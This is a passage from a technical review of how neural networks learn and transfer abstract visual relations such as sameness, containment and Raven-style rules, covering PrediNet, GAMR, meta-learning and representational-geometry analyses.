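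*Regression Residual Reasoning with Pseudo-labeled Contrastive Learning* (2024) raises a similar worry about the benchmark as a whole. It argues that networks for abstract visual reasoning tend to match appearances without understanding the rules, and it introduces a harder benchmark called MC2R. Each MC2R problem has five images, two of which break the rule in some small way. Li and colleagues report that ResNet-50, trained on 10,000 problems per rule, scored 75.3 percent on MC2R, compared with 93.7 percent on CVR. Random guessing is right less often on MC2R (10 percent of the time instead of 25), but that explains only part of the drop. ResNet-50 achieved 92 percent of the possible improvement over guessing on CVR and 73 percent on MC2R. PR-A2CL scored 90.4 percent on MC2R, so the harder problems are learnable with enough data.

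### Learning related quantities together

An earlier experiment on quantities avoids the problem of extra images, because every image has labels for all the tasks. Pezzelle, Sorodoc and Bernardi (2018), in *Comparatives, Quantifiers, Proportions*, generated 17,000 scenes containing 3 to 20 animals and artefacts such as mugs. They trained a network to do the following for each scene:

- say whether there were more animals than artefacts, fewer, or the same number
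- predict how likely people were to describe the animals with each of nine expressions, such as "few" or "most"
- pick the proportion of animals from 17 options

The network used its early layers for all three tasks, its middle layers for the expressions and the proportion, and its last layers only for the proportion. A network trained on the proportion task alone got 65.9 percent right, while the network trained on the tasks together got 91.8 percent. Accuracy on the comparison task also rose, from 90.2 to 99.5 percent.

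The gain was even bigger for unfamiliar numbers of objects. A scene that is 20 percent animals can have one animal and four artefacts, or three and twelve. Pezzelle and colleagues left one such combination for each proportion out of training. On these combinations, the joint network chose the right proportion 53.9 percent of the time, while the network trained on proportion alone did so 5.9 percent of the time, which is chance. The network trained on proportion alone had apparently memorised the answer for each combination it saw in training.

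The extra tasks clearly helped the network in a way that the same images with one label could not, but the tasks were very closely related. Pezzelle and colleagues derived the labels for the nine expressions from the proportion of animals, using the choices people had made for similar scenes. Those labels therefore gave the network an approximate answer to the hardest task, with "few" and "almost none" both likely at 20 percent. A network that learns them also learns that 20 percent is close to 25 percent and far from 80. This is a more specific benefit than general practice at judging quantities. The joint network also had more layers for the proportion task than the separate one, so some of its advantage may come from depth.

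Including a less closely related task lowered accuracy. When Pezzelle and colleagues replaced the proportion task with giving the exact number of animals, the joint network got 47.8 percent right on the new task, compared with 96.6 percent for a network trained only on that task. Accuracy on the comparison task also fell, to 85.4 percent. The researchers link this to evidence that absolute numbers also interfere with people's judgements of proportion.

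That explanation may be right, but the order of the tasks mattered just as much. When the proportion task was moved to the early layers and the comparison task to the last, the joint network scored about 8 percent on proportions, although the tasks and images had not changed. So joint training can give poor results because of how the network is arranged, even when the tasks are compatible.

### Does varied training produce a general same-different rule?

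For identity, researchers have studied training on many kinds of shape under a single rule. According to Gupta and colleagues, Puebla and Bowers (2022) found that ResNets pretrained on ImageNet learned to judge sameness for shapes like those in their training images but did much worse on other kinds. Even after training on every kind but one, the networks could not reliably judge the remaining kind, and ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNet-152 were at chance on shapes made of lines.

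Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, got far better results by training on less varied same-different tasks. They used four kinds of object: irregular outlines like those in the SVRT, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real objects. They fine-tuned each network on one kind and tested it on the other three.

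The best network was a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, which trains a network to match images to their captions. After fine-tuning on only the irregular outlines, it averaged 97.8 percent on the other three kinds, though one run in five did substantially worse. Without pretraining, neither a ResNet-50 nor a vision transformer got above chance on new irregular outlines, even after training on outlines of that kind.

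Pretraining had evidently supplied much of what the transformer needed. When Tartaglini and colleagues kept its weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features, it was already 80 to 100 percent accurate on new objects of the training kind. Fine-tuning affected which features the network compared. After fine-tuning on coloured, textured shapes, the same transformer averaged only 68.5 percent on the other kinds, because it could often compare colour or texture instead of shape. Irregular outlines have neither, so a network trained on them had to compare shapes. In this experiment, training on one kind of image without colour or texture seems to have mattered more than adding further kinds.

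Gupta and colleagues kept the varied shapes but changed how the network learned from them. They used small convolutional networks without pretraining. With ordinary joint training on all ten kinds of shape, average accuracy stayed near chance (50 percent), even on new images of those ten kinds. There were exceptions, such as the shallowest network's 99 percent on one kind, but the deeper networks learned almost nothing.

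Ordinary joint training looks for a single set of weights φ that makes the total error across tasks small:

minimise Σ Lₜ(φ)

Here Lₜ is the error on task t, which in this experiment means one kind of shape. Meta-learning looks instead for starting weights θ that work well after a small adjustment for each task:

minimise Σ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

The gradient ∇Lₜ(θ) gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error, and α sets the step size. Each round of training uses one kind of shape. A copy of the network adjusts its weights on 4 to 10 labelled images and then classifies three different images. The training program changes the starting weights to reduce the error on those three. Memorising the first images doesn't help, and neither does a feature that happens to separate them but not the next three.

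Both methods used the same images, so the difference in results came from the method. The meta-learned network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect on new images of the ten kinds, and it transferred well to most kinds left out of training. It did worst on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes, which Puebla and Bowers had also found hardest for ResNets.

| Experiment | Pretraining | Same-different training | Result on new kinds of shape |
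| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puebla and Bowers | Labelled photographs | Many kinds, ordinary training | Unreliable, and at chance on lines |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | Images with captions | Irregular outlines only, ordinary training | 97.8 percent on average |
| Gupta and colleagues | None | Nine kinds, meta-learning | About 95 percent or better on seven of ten |

Puebla and Bowers' networks had more varied same-different training than the transformer of Tartaglini and colleagues, but generalised worse. The comparison isn't clean because the networks and test shapes also differed, and none of these experiments tested the CLIP transformer on the lines that the ResNets failed on. But it rules out the simple idea that training on enough kinds of shape produces a general rule.

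The ordinary networks in the meta-learning comparison failed to learn the training shapes at all, so their results don't show whether a network that had learned them would have transferred. If the tests on held-out shapes used the same kind of rounds as training, the meta-learned network could adjust to a few labelled examples of each new kind before being tested on it. Puebla and Bowers' ResNets apparently had no such examples. Ten images are too few to teach a network identity from nothing, but they might be enough to adapt an existing comparison to thin lines.

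A suitable design can also reduce the need for variety in training. *Mind the GAP* (2024) describes a network that processes an image as a series of small glimpses. It learned sameness from one SVRT problem and then did consistently well on 13 other kinds of shape, with slightly lower accuracy on straight lines and rectangles. Lines are often among the hard cases across different networks and training methods.

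### How much variety does a network need?

Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, worked out a mathematical answer for a very simple network. It receives two vectors, z₁ and z₂, and has to say whether they are identical. A network can do this by computing

|s(z₁) + s(z₂)| − ρ |s(z₁) − s(z₂)|

and answering "same" if the result is positive. Here s(z) is the sum of the numbers in z, and ρ is a weight. If the vectors are identical, the second term is zero and the result is positive, whatever the vectors are. If they differ, a large ρ usually makes the result negative. For random vectors this happens with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, or about 94 percent when ρ is 10. A network with many units can make similar comparisons in many directions and so make fewer mistakes.

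Whether training finds this solution depends on how much the network's internal features change during training, which Tong and Pehlevan call richness. In the rich case, their approximate formula for accuracy on new vectors gives about 91 percent after training on three different vectors and 97 percent after five. In the "lazy" case, the features barely change from their random starting values. The network can still learn the task, but the number of different training vectors it needs may grow with the square of the vectors' length.

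Experiments with images gave mostly similar results. Tong and Pehlevan trained simple networks to compare random black-and-white patterns and pentominoes (shapes made of five squares). Richer networks needed far fewer training patterns and shapes to generalise to new ones, and larger images harmed their performance less. Two networks can therefore need very different amounts of variety to learn the same rule, which may partly explain why experiments on sameness have long produced conflicting results. But the richest network did worst at judging whether two photographs showed the same category of thing, possibly because it had overfitted to its training photographs.

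## Can what was learned on some rules be reused for an untrained one?

Networks have sometimes reached about 85 or 90 percent accuracy on rules they were not trained on. In the main experiments, however, the untrained rule always depended on a relation the network had already practised, such as identity or containment. The evidence shows that networks can reuse a practised relation in a new rule, but not that they can handle a new relation without training on it.

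### How the PrediNet compares objects

The most carefully controlled evidence comes from the PrediNet, a module that Shanahan and colleagues placed between a convolutional layer and a small output network. The convolutional layer represents each of 25 overlapping image patches, arranged 5 by 5, with 32 numbers from its filters and two for the patch's position. The patches form the rows of a 25-by-34 matrix L.

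The PrediNet itself has 32 heads that work side by side. Each head picks out two objects and compares them in four steps:

1. It computes two search vectors, q₁ = ℓU₁ and q₂ = ℓU₂. Here ℓ is the whole of L written out as one long row, so what the head looks for can depend on the entire image. U₁ and U₂ are weights that belong to this head alone.
2. It scores every patch against each search vector, using K = LV, and turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function). Each object is then a weighted average of the patches: e₁ = softmax(q₁Kᵀ)L and e₂ = softmax(q₂Kᵀ)L.
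3. It projects both objects onto 16 numbers and subtracts: d = e₁S − e₂S.
4. It outputs the 16 differences and the positions of the two objects: r = (d, p₁, p₂).

For example, if one column of S measures redness, one entry of d is the difference in redness between the two objects. If the objects match, every entry of d that doesn't depend on position is zero, whatever the objects look like.

All the heads share V and S, so the network learns a single set of 16 comparisons and applies it to 32 pairs. The PrediNet then passes on all 32 results side by side, 640 numbers in total, whereas a relation network merges its pairs into one sum or average. (The fixed number of heads limits how many pairs it can compare at once.)

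An attention head is not required to select whole shapes. Shanahan and colleagues mapped the attention weights and found that most heads focused on the centres of single shapes, but some covered halves, corners or large parts of the background. In a task about the colour and shape of two objects, a few of the heads that attended to both objects were enough to match the full network's accuracy.

### The Relations Game

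Shanahan and colleagues tested the PrediNet on the Relations Game, a set of tasks about coloured shapes on a 3 by 3 grid. The training shapes are pentominoes. The test images contain either hexominoes, which are made of six squares, or striped squares, all in new colours. Two objects match only if they have the same shape, orientation and colour.

In the "between" task, three objects form a line and the network must determine whether the outer two match. In other tasks, it must determine whether a row or column follows a given pattern. Three objects can form five patterns: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC, where equal letters stand for matching objects. In "match rows", the network must determine whether two rows of three objects follow the same pattern. For example, two circles followed by a star match two squares followed by a triangle, because both rows are AAB.

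Shanahan and colleagues tested frozen transfer by recording learning on the training tasks and, under three conditions, on the held-out tasks: without earlier training, with the trained convolutional layer and central module frozen, and with only the trained convolutional layer carried over. The output network had a single hidden layer of eight units, so it could not solve much of a task on its own.

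They compared the PrediNet with four other central modules: a one-layer fully connected network, a two-layer one, a relation network, and multi-head attention, the mechanism used in transformers. The table gives results for the striped squares, so both the rule and the shapes were new.

| Training tasks | Held-out tasks | PrediNet | Other modules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Between" | Column patterns AAB, ABA and ABB | 90 percent | All below 90 percent |
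| Five column patterns | Five row patterns | 85 percent | All at chance |
| Three column patterns | Match rows | Did well | All at chance |
| Three row patterns | Match rows | About as good as after columns | Two did at least as well |

The first result is surprising because "between" requires comparing only the outer two objects, while AAB and ABB also depend on neighbouring objects. It probably occurs because the heads share S. Once training on the outer pair has made S sensitive to identity, every other head uses the same comparison, including any that select neighbours. The output network then need only learn which heads to use. The trained convolutional layer alone did not account for the improvement.

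The modules differed most clearly on the change from columns to rows. A fully connected layer has different weights for each position, so learning to compare objects one above the other does not teach it to compare objects side by side. Multi-head attention shares its weights across positions but still stayed at chance, so the PrediNet's explicit subtraction may also matter. The relation network's failure is weaker evidence about transfer, because it did poorly on these tasks even when trained on them directly. On the simple task of judging whether two objects match, it scored only 73 percent with new shapes, while the PrediNet scored 100 percent.

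The PrediNet had no clear advantage when it trained on row patterns and then had to match rows. Two of the other modules could reuse what they had learned at least as well, as long as the orientation stayed the same. So the PrediNet's main benefit in these experiments was that its comparisons still worked when the objects were arranged differently.

*Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (2024) points out that knowing which pairs of objects match is enough to solve any of the tasks it took from the Relations Game. These include "match rows", which sounds much more abstract than recognising a pattern because it concerns a relation between relations. Solving it takes three comparisons in each row and a check that the two sets of results agree. Training on row patterns already involves all three comparisons.

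### Does it help to separate the objects first?

If the PrediNet works by comparing objects, it should do better when given one vector per object. *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations* (Spies, Russo and Shanahan, 2022) tested this by replacing the convolutional features with such vectors, called slots. Some networks used slot attention, which had learned to separate objects by reconstructing images. Others received the true properties of every object, to show how well perfect slots could work. The shapes stayed the same throughout, so only the rule changed. Scores are in percent, and guessing gives 50.

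| Module and input | "Between" to column patterns | "Between" to match rows | Match rows to row patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrediNet, convolutional features | 87 | 66 | 74 |
| PrediNet, learned slots | 73 | 53 | 59 |
| PrediNet, true objects | 86 | 58 | 85 |
| Relation network, convolutional features | 53 | 52 | 52 |
| Relation network, learned slots | 70 | 49 | 49 |
| Relation network, true objects | 75 | 63 | 55 |

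The first column largely reproduces the earlier transfer from "between" to column patterns, with 87 percent accuracy for the original kind of PrediNet. Learned slots made the PrediNet worse on all three transfers. Spies and colleagues found that slot attention often missed objects, and a rule that depends on all six can't be checked when one is missing. Giving the PrediNet the true objects raised accuracy on row patterns from 59 to 85 percent, so imperfect slots caused much of the problem there.

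Even with the true objects, the PrediNet scored only 58 percent when it went from "between" to matching rows, so imperfect object representations were only part of the problem. Spies and colleagues give two reasons. A network that works from slots does not automatically treat a relation between two objects as the same after the pair moves or turns. The PrediNet also cannot apply a relation repeatedly by itself, so several heads have to learn to make the same comparison on different pairs. Training does little to encourage this if it never requires more than one comparison.

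In the original experiments, a PrediNet trained on three patterns could go on to match rows, while training on "between" alone prepared it poorly for that task. The three patterns require the network to compare several pairs in the same image, which may matter more than the number of rules. This comparison is only suggestive, though, because the experiments also differ in other ways, including the number of heads (32 in the original and 16 in the later version).

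Spies and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out rules improved when they penalised large weights in the comparisons, which pushed each comparison to use fewer features. Accuracy improved more with convolutional features than with slots. This fits the idea that a comparison transfers better when it does not depend on incidental details of the training task.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly replicated the PrediNet's transfer to held-out rules. Later work has mostly used the Relations Game for other purposes. *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* measured how many examples a network needs to learn each task, and *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) tested networks on new shapes. Newer designs still use a shared comparison. In 2026, Say Eren and colleagues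 converted each slot into a string of bits and used the same learned lookup tables to compare the corresponding bits of every pair of slots.

### Following an instruction for a new task

Shanahan and colleagues needed labelled examples to define each held-out rule. Yang and colleagues did without them by giving their network instructions in words. They built the 44 tasks in their COG dataset from eight operators, which do the following:

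- select objects by colour, shape, place or time
- read off an object's colour, shape or location (three operators)
- check whether a selection contains anything
- test whether two attributes are equal
- combine two yes-or-no answers
- choose between two sub-tasks, depending on a yes-or-no answer

Each task uses 2 to 11 of these operations. A program builds the task's instruction from a piece of text for each operation. For example, "exist now red circle" is the instruction to determine whether the current image contains a red circle.

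The network processes each image in several steps. At every step, a controller focuses on some of the instruction's words and on part of the image, and a short-term memory stores locations from earlier images. This lets the network carry out a long instruction piece by piece, and it can follow a new instruction by using familiar steps in a different order.

When Yang and colleagues left each task out of training in turn, the networks could do most of the held-out tasks immediately, but not all. The average of 85.4 percent on held-out tasks overstates typical performance because it counts only the best of ten networks for each task. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the value they measured for overall accuracy on trained tasks, a typical network would score about 81 percent on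 a held-out task. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would score about 70 percent. Both figures are far above the 26.7 percent expected from guessing, so the selection doesn't explain the transfer.

Leaving out one task also removes very little from training. Yang and colleagues count selecting an object by colour and selecting one by shape as different tasks, so a held-out task can have a close relative among the other 43. They found some evidence that the network represents such relatives systematically: in a sample of six tasks, changing a task from shape to colour shifted the controller's average activity in roughly the same direction each time. The transfer experiment also used an easy setting, with four images and at most one irrelevant object in each. On trained tasks, accuracy fell substantially when the images contained more irrelevant objects.

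### Moving between related problems

In *GAMR*, Vaishnav and Serre (2022) tested zero-shot transfer between SVRT problems. Their Guided Attention Model for (visual) Reasoning examines an image in four steps. At each step, a controller generates a search vector, focuses on the parts of the image that match it, and saves a summary in memory. A small network then compares all pairs of summaries and adds up the results. This works like a relation network, but the four summaries give 16 ordered pairs (including each summary with itself), whereas the cells of an 8 by 8 grid would give 4,096.

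Each network trained on 10,000 images from a single problem, so this experiment does not test joint training. To avoid the naming problem, Vaishnav and Serre chose pairs of problems that share a relation and made sure the related categories had the same label. For example, if "two shapes match" was category 1 in training, "three shapes match" was category 1 in the test. The scores below are percentages, and guessing gives 50.

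| Trained on | Tested on | GAMR | ResNet-50 with self-attention | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: two shapes match | 5: four shapes form two matching pairs | 72.1 | 53.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 15: four shapes in a square all match | 92.5 | 92.1 | 78.9 |
| 1 | 22: three shapes in a row all match | 84.9 | 80.1 | 67.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 92.6 | 85.7 | 92.3 |
| 5 | 15 | 84.4 | 62.7 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 22 | 76.5 | 55.7 | 50.2 |
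| 7: three matching pairs or two matching triples | 22 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 50.4 |
| 21: one shape is a rotated and resized copy of the other | 15 | 90.5 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| 23: two small shapes, on the same side of a large outline or not | 8: a small shape inside a large one | 85.8 | 58.9 | 59.3 |

GAMR averaged 85 percent over the nine tests, compared with 69 percent for the ResNet with self-attention and 63 percent for the ordinary ResNet. The ordinary ResNet performed at chance on only some of the tests, although Vaishnav and Serre describe it as performing at chance. It did about as well as GAMR when trained on problem 1 and tested on problem 5, and when trained on 5 and tested on 1.

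High accuracy on the identity problems doesn't require much flexibility. A network can solve problems 1, 5, 15 and 22 by answering "yes" whenever it finds two matching shapes, as long as images in the other category contain no matches. Vaishnav and Serre found that GAMR did something similar. After training on problem 5, it attended to only one of the two matching pairs. After training on problem 22, it could not solve problem 7, where both categories contain matching shapes and the network has to group and count them. Training on the more demanding problem 7 was better preparation, and GAMR then scored 83.8 percent on problem 22.

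The transfer from problem 23 to problem 8 is the best evidence that the network learned containment. Problem 23 asks whether two small shapes are on the same side of a large outline, while problem 8 has only one small shape. To succeed, the network must have learned something like "exactly one shape is inside", and Vaishnav and Serre suggest that it counted the shapes inside. The spread of the black pixels is a possible shortcut in problem 8, but a network trained on problem 23 is less likely to have learned it because it should be less useful there. One category in problem 23 includes both the most compact images (both small shapes inside) and the most spread-out ones (both outside).

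GAMR also transferred what it learned from a complicated rule to a simpler one. After learning to match shapes of different sizes, it scored 94.1 percent on shapes of equal size. After learning to match shapes that differed in both size and rotation, it scored 90.9 percent on identical, unrotated ones. This was probably easier than transferring from CVR's composed rules to its elementary ones, because GAMR's simpler test still had two shapes and was a special case of the trained rule, with no resizing or rotation.

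### Learning a composition from twenty images

Vaishnav and Serre also tested whether GAMR could combine two learned rules. For example, they trained it to judge whether two shapes match (problem 1) and whether four shapes form a square (problem 10). They then froze most of the network and trained the output layer and one layer that combines features on problem 15, where four shapes form a square and may or may not match. With only ten images per category, GAMR adapted quickly to this and two other combinations.

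Such a gain could come partly from familiarity with the images. To measure this effect, Vaishnav (2023), in *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture*, first trained a ResNet-50 on 115,000 SVRT images with shuffled labels, so it could learn what the shapes looked like but not the rules. Vaishnav then froze its convolutional layers and trained the rest on each problem. This network did better than one trained from scratch and one first trained on ordinary photographs, but it still had not fully learned the rules of the hardest same-different problems after 15,000 examples.

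The GAMR experiment had a control for familiarity. A network first trained on problems 5 and 17, which Vaishnav and Serre considered unrelated to the compositions, stayed at chance after fine-tuning on twenty labelled images. But problem 5 is about matching pairs, and in the zero-shot tests a network trained only on it scored 84.4 percent on problem 15, one of the three compositions. It is unclear why the control network did no better than chance. Perhaps the extra problem or the brief fine-tuning disrupted what it had learned, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the control is weak evidence that GAMR was combining the right rules.

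### From equal objects to equal relations

*Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) studies a composed rule that uses identity three times. The network receives two pairs, (a, b) and (c, d), and should output yes if the two items are identical in both pairs or different in both. The inputs are random vectors rather than images, so the network doesn't have to find objects. The test vectors never occur in training.

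They first trained a small network on simple equality. Its hidden layer computes

g(a, b) = max(0, [a; b]W + c₀)

where [a; b] is the two vectors joined end to end, W and c₀ are learned weights, and negative values become zero. An output layer then turns the result into "same" or "different". For the new task, Geiger and colleagues used the same hidden layer three times:

h₁ = g(a, b), h₂ = g(c, d), h₃ = g(h₁, h₂)

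The original output layer then reads h₃. In effect, the network compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and compares the two results.

The network scored above chance on the new task before any training on it, and became nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. An ordinary network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples to reach its best performance, and one with a single hidden layer needed nearly 100,000. Geiger and colleagues point to a parallel in chimpanzees. Those that had practised judging whether two objects match could later solve the task with pairs, while those without that practice could not.

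The zero-shot result is weaker than it sounds. Geiger and colleagues show that a network can solve simple equality by computing a − b and b − a and setting negative values to zero. The hidden result is all zeros for a matching pair and not all zeros for a differing pair. A network that compared two such results exactly would get three of the four kinds of question right. It would fail only when both pairs differ, because two differing pairs almost always produce different results. With the four kinds equally common, it would score 75 percent without treating "different" as a single relation that two pairs can share. The trained networks did persistently worst when both pairs differed. Before further training, they also did poorly when both pairs matched, so they had a general tendency to answer "different".

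The rapid learning afterwards is better evidence that the earlier training was useful. But Geiger and colleagues chose by hand where to reuse the comparison and in what order, so their network did not have to learn that the new task consisted of three equality judgements. Learning this is arguably the hardest part of applying old knowledge to a new rule. In the Relations Game, by contrast, the output network had to learn from examples which comparisons to use.

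### What the held-out tasks shared with training

| Training | Held-out task | Familiar from training | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Between" | Column patterns | Identity | Which pairs matter |
| Column patterns | Row patterns | Identity and all five patterns | Orientation |
| 43 COG tasks | The remaining task | Mostly the same operators and words | Their arrangement |
| Problem 23 | Problem 8 | Containment | The number of small shapes |
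| Equality of two vectors | Equality between pairs | Equality | Comparing the results of comparisons |

None of these tests resembles training on identity and containment and then testing on contact. The closest are between problems 2 and 11, where GAMR scored over 95 percent in both directions. In problem 2, a small shape is inside a large one, either near its edge or further in. In problem 11, two shapes either touch from the outside or stay apart. But both problems depend on how close two outlines are, and Vaishnav and Serre found that the network focused on where the shapes met. This again suggests that the network reused a comparison rather than learning a new one.

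A stricter version of the COG experiment would leave out every task that tests whether two attributes are equal, instead of one task at a time. But the network would then have no training on the instruction for equality, so frozen transfer would suit this test better. A small output network could learn contact from the frozen features of a PrediNet trained only on identity, and comparing this with a PrediNet trained on several relations would show whether variety helps. If both did equally badly, it would mean that the networks can reuse specific comparisons but not a general skill at relations.

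## Why do some unseen rules stay distinct inside a network?

An unseen rule stays distinct if images that follow it produce similar features inside the network and images that follow other rules produce different ones. The network can then tell the rule from others without further training. Shang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They found that some relations carried over to unseen rules much better than others, and that how well a network had learned a relation was a poor predictor of whether it would carry over.

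### Forty rules, five of them unseen

The task, SimplifiedRPM, is a reduced version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of pictures. Each row has three panels, and each panel contains one to nine objects. Each rule applies one of ten relations to one of four attributes: shape, size, shade, or number and position (counted as one attribute).

| Type | Relations | Example |
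| --- | --- | --- |
| Progression | Constant, or up or down by 1 or 2 | 4 objects, then 3, then 2 |
| Arithmetic | Addition and subtraction | 2 objects, then 3, then 5 |
| Logical | AND, OR and XOR | AND: the third panel has only shapes that appear in both of the first two |

Shang and colleagues trained each network to label rows with their rules, using 35 of the 40 rules and 10,000 rows per rule. They then tested it on the other five rules by having it match a sample row to one of two choices. For this test, they ignored the network's labels and compared the features it uses to compute them.

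Each relation was held out for at most one attribute per network, so a network tested on "constant shape" had always trained on constant size, constant shade and constant number.

The study compared four networks: a ResNet-50, a vision transformer, the Wild Relation Network (WReN) and the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL). WReN computes features for each pair of panels and adds them up. SCL applies the same small filters to every feature of the three panels, so a filter that detects that a value stays constant can do so for a feature that measures shape as well as for one that measures size.

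All four models did better than chance on the held-out rules. SCL made the fewest errors, followed by the vision transformer, while WReN and ResNet-50 did worst. SCL had also generalised best to held-out rules on the older Procedurally Generated Matrices dataset.

### People and networks on the same trials

Shang and colleagues also tested 25 people on trials covering 13 pairs of rules. After three practice trials with other rules, the participants chose wrongly 27.0 percent of the time. SCL networks that had trained on neither rule of a pair chose wrongly on 26.8 percent of the same trials.

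Besides having a similar average, SCL tended to make more errors on the pairs where people made more. Its errors had a rank correlation of 0.62 with people's errors and 0.90 with the time people took to answer. None of the other networks showed a significant positive correlation with people's errors, and WReN's was −0.67, so it tended to do better where people did worse. These figures are rough because they come from only 13 pairs. On four pairs, people did little or no better than guessing, and in all four the sample row followed a logical rule.

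SCL matched the participants' scores after training on 350,000 labelled rows, so the equal scores don't mean that it learns rules as efficiently as people do. The participants had no such training, though they had probably met similar rules in everyday life, as Shang and colleagues point out.

### Why arithmetic didn't carry over

All four networks were much more accurate on arithmetic rules than on logical ones when tested on new rows that followed trained rules. This advantage disappeared on held-out rules. WReN and the vision transformer made more errors on arithmetic rules than on logical rules or progressions, and ResNet-50 made more on arithmetic rules than on logical ones. SCL did about equally badly on arithmetic and logical rules, and much better on progressions.

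The networks apparently learned each arithmetic rule separately for each attribute. A network can learn which numbers of objects go together and which shades go together without representing both as addition. The task may also make arithmetic especially hard to transfer. Numbers of objects can be added directly, but for shape the rule adds index numbers that the researchers assigned to seven shapes, such as triangle and star. Nothing in the images shows that one shape plus another equals a third, so the network has to learn the order of the shapes from other rules. Comparing transfer to number with transfer to shape would show how much this arbitrary numbering affects the results.

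### The geometry of a rule

A network represents each row as a list of numbers (400 in SCL), which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The rows that follow one rule form a cloud of points. Suppose the sample and the correct choice follow rule a, and the wrong choice follows rule b. The network makes an error when the sample lies closer to the wrong choice, in cloud b, than to the correct choice, in cloud a.

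Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a theory of how people and networks learn new concepts from a few examples. Shang and colleagues used it to estimate how often these errors occur. The estimate depends on four quantities, where Rₐ² is the average squared distance of cloud a's points from their centre:

- **Signal, S:** the squared distance between the centres of the two clouds, divided by Rₐ².
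- **Bias, B:** the difference in spread, R_b²/Rₐ² − 1. It is negative if cloud a is more spread out than cloud b.
- **Dimensionality, D:** roughly the number of directions in which cloud a varies substantially. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². A cloud that varies equally in 20 directions has D = 20, and one stretched along a single line has D = 1.
- **Overlap, O:** how much the two clouds vary along the line between their centres. It equals S(vₐ + v_b), where vₐ and v_b are the variances of the clouds along that line, divided by Rₐ².

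These give a signal-to-noise ratio and an error rate:

SNR = ½ (S + B) / √(1/D + O)

error = H(SNR)

H(x) is the Gaussian tail, the proportion of a bell curve that lies more than x standard deviations above the mean.

The formula follows from comparing the squared distance between the sample and the wrong choice with the squared distance between the sample and the right one. On average, the first is larger by S + B, in units of Rₐ². The difference varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 2√(1/D + O), and dividing by that 2 gives the ½ in the formula. (The first version of Shang and colleagues' paper omits the ½.) High dimensionality helps because random deviations in many directions partly cancel. The formula leaves out some smaller terms.

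For example, suppose two clouds have the same spread, so B = 0, and both vary equally in the same D directions, including the line between their centres. Each cloud then has 1/D of its variance along that line, so O = 2S/D.

| Change | S | D | SNR | Predicted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.5 | 20 | 0.25/√0.10 = 0.79 | 21 percent |
| Centres twice as far apart, with a quarter of the dimensions | 2 | 5 | 1/√1.00 = 1 | 16 percent |
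| Centres twice as far apart, with all the dimensions | 2 | 20 | 1/√0.25 = 2 | 2 percent |

Doubling the distance between the centres would nearly eliminate errors if the clouds kept their 20 dimensions, but most of that benefit would disappear if they shrank to five.

The bias can make a pair of rules hard to distinguish in one direction and easy in the other. Suppose cloud b has half the squared spread of cloud a, and S = 0.5 when the sample follows rule a. Then B = −0.5, so the numerator is zero and the network guesses at random, even though the clouds' centres are apart. When the sample follows rule b, S and B are both 1, so the numerator is 2.

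The predictions closely matched the measured errors for held-out rules in all four networks. However, calculating these predictions requires measuring the clouds of the held-out rules, so the formula explains why a rule transferred but can't predict from the training rules alone which other rules will transfer.

Signal explained most of the differences between types of relation. Progressions had the highest signal in SCL and the vision transformer, and arithmetic had the lowest in WReN. Dimensionality did not explain these differences, since progressions had the lowest dimensionality in ResNet-50 and the vision transformer despite their low error rates.

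### How training compresses unseen rules

Training increased the signal between held-out rules in all four networks. In ResNet-50, WReN and the vision transformer, it also increased dimensionality and reduced overlap relative to signal, both of which help keep the rules distinct. In SCL, both measures got worse, but the signal rose so much that SCL still made the fewest errors.

Shang and colleagues attribute this to compression. To assign 35 labels, a network needs features that separate 35 rules. They found that the features of the trained rules varied mainly in 35 directions. They propose that training gradually pulls the features of all rows into this smaller space, including rows that follow unseen rules, and shrinks variation that doesn't help distinguish the trained rules. The unseen rules then become easier to separate if they differ in the remaining directions, but their clouds also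 lose dimensions.

To test this, they followed each network through training and correlated the signal between held-out rules with dimensionality and with alignment, the share of the held-out rules' variance that lay in the 35 main directions of the trained rules. Compression predicts a negative correlation with dimensionality and a positive one with alignment.

| Network | Signal and dimensionality | Signal and alignment |
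| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| WReN | −0.41 | 0.29 |
| Vision transformer | −0.37 | 0.38 |
| SCL | −0.77 | 0.90 |

Shang and colleagues call compression a general mechanism across architectures. The correlations support this strongly for SCL, modestly for WReN and the vision transformer, and hardly at all for ResNet-50. The correlations also exclude the early part of training, before the features of the trained rules had settled into a stable number of dimensions. Two measures that change together during training may also both depend on something else.

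If compression does occur, it is fairly unlikely to remove the features needed for SimplifiedRPM's held-out rules, because each of these rules uses a relation and an attribute that also appear in trained rules. Transfer could be much worse for a relation missing from training altogether. For example, a network trained on identity and containment might discard small gaps between outlines, which it would need to judge contact.

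The harm from losing dimensions may also depend on how much the network learns about the new task. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes a related theory that also uses four geometric properties to predict transfer. Researchers tested it on artificial networks and on data from rats and monkeys. According to this theory, compressed representations are better early in learning, and higher-dimensional ones are better later.

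### Does training for better geometry help?

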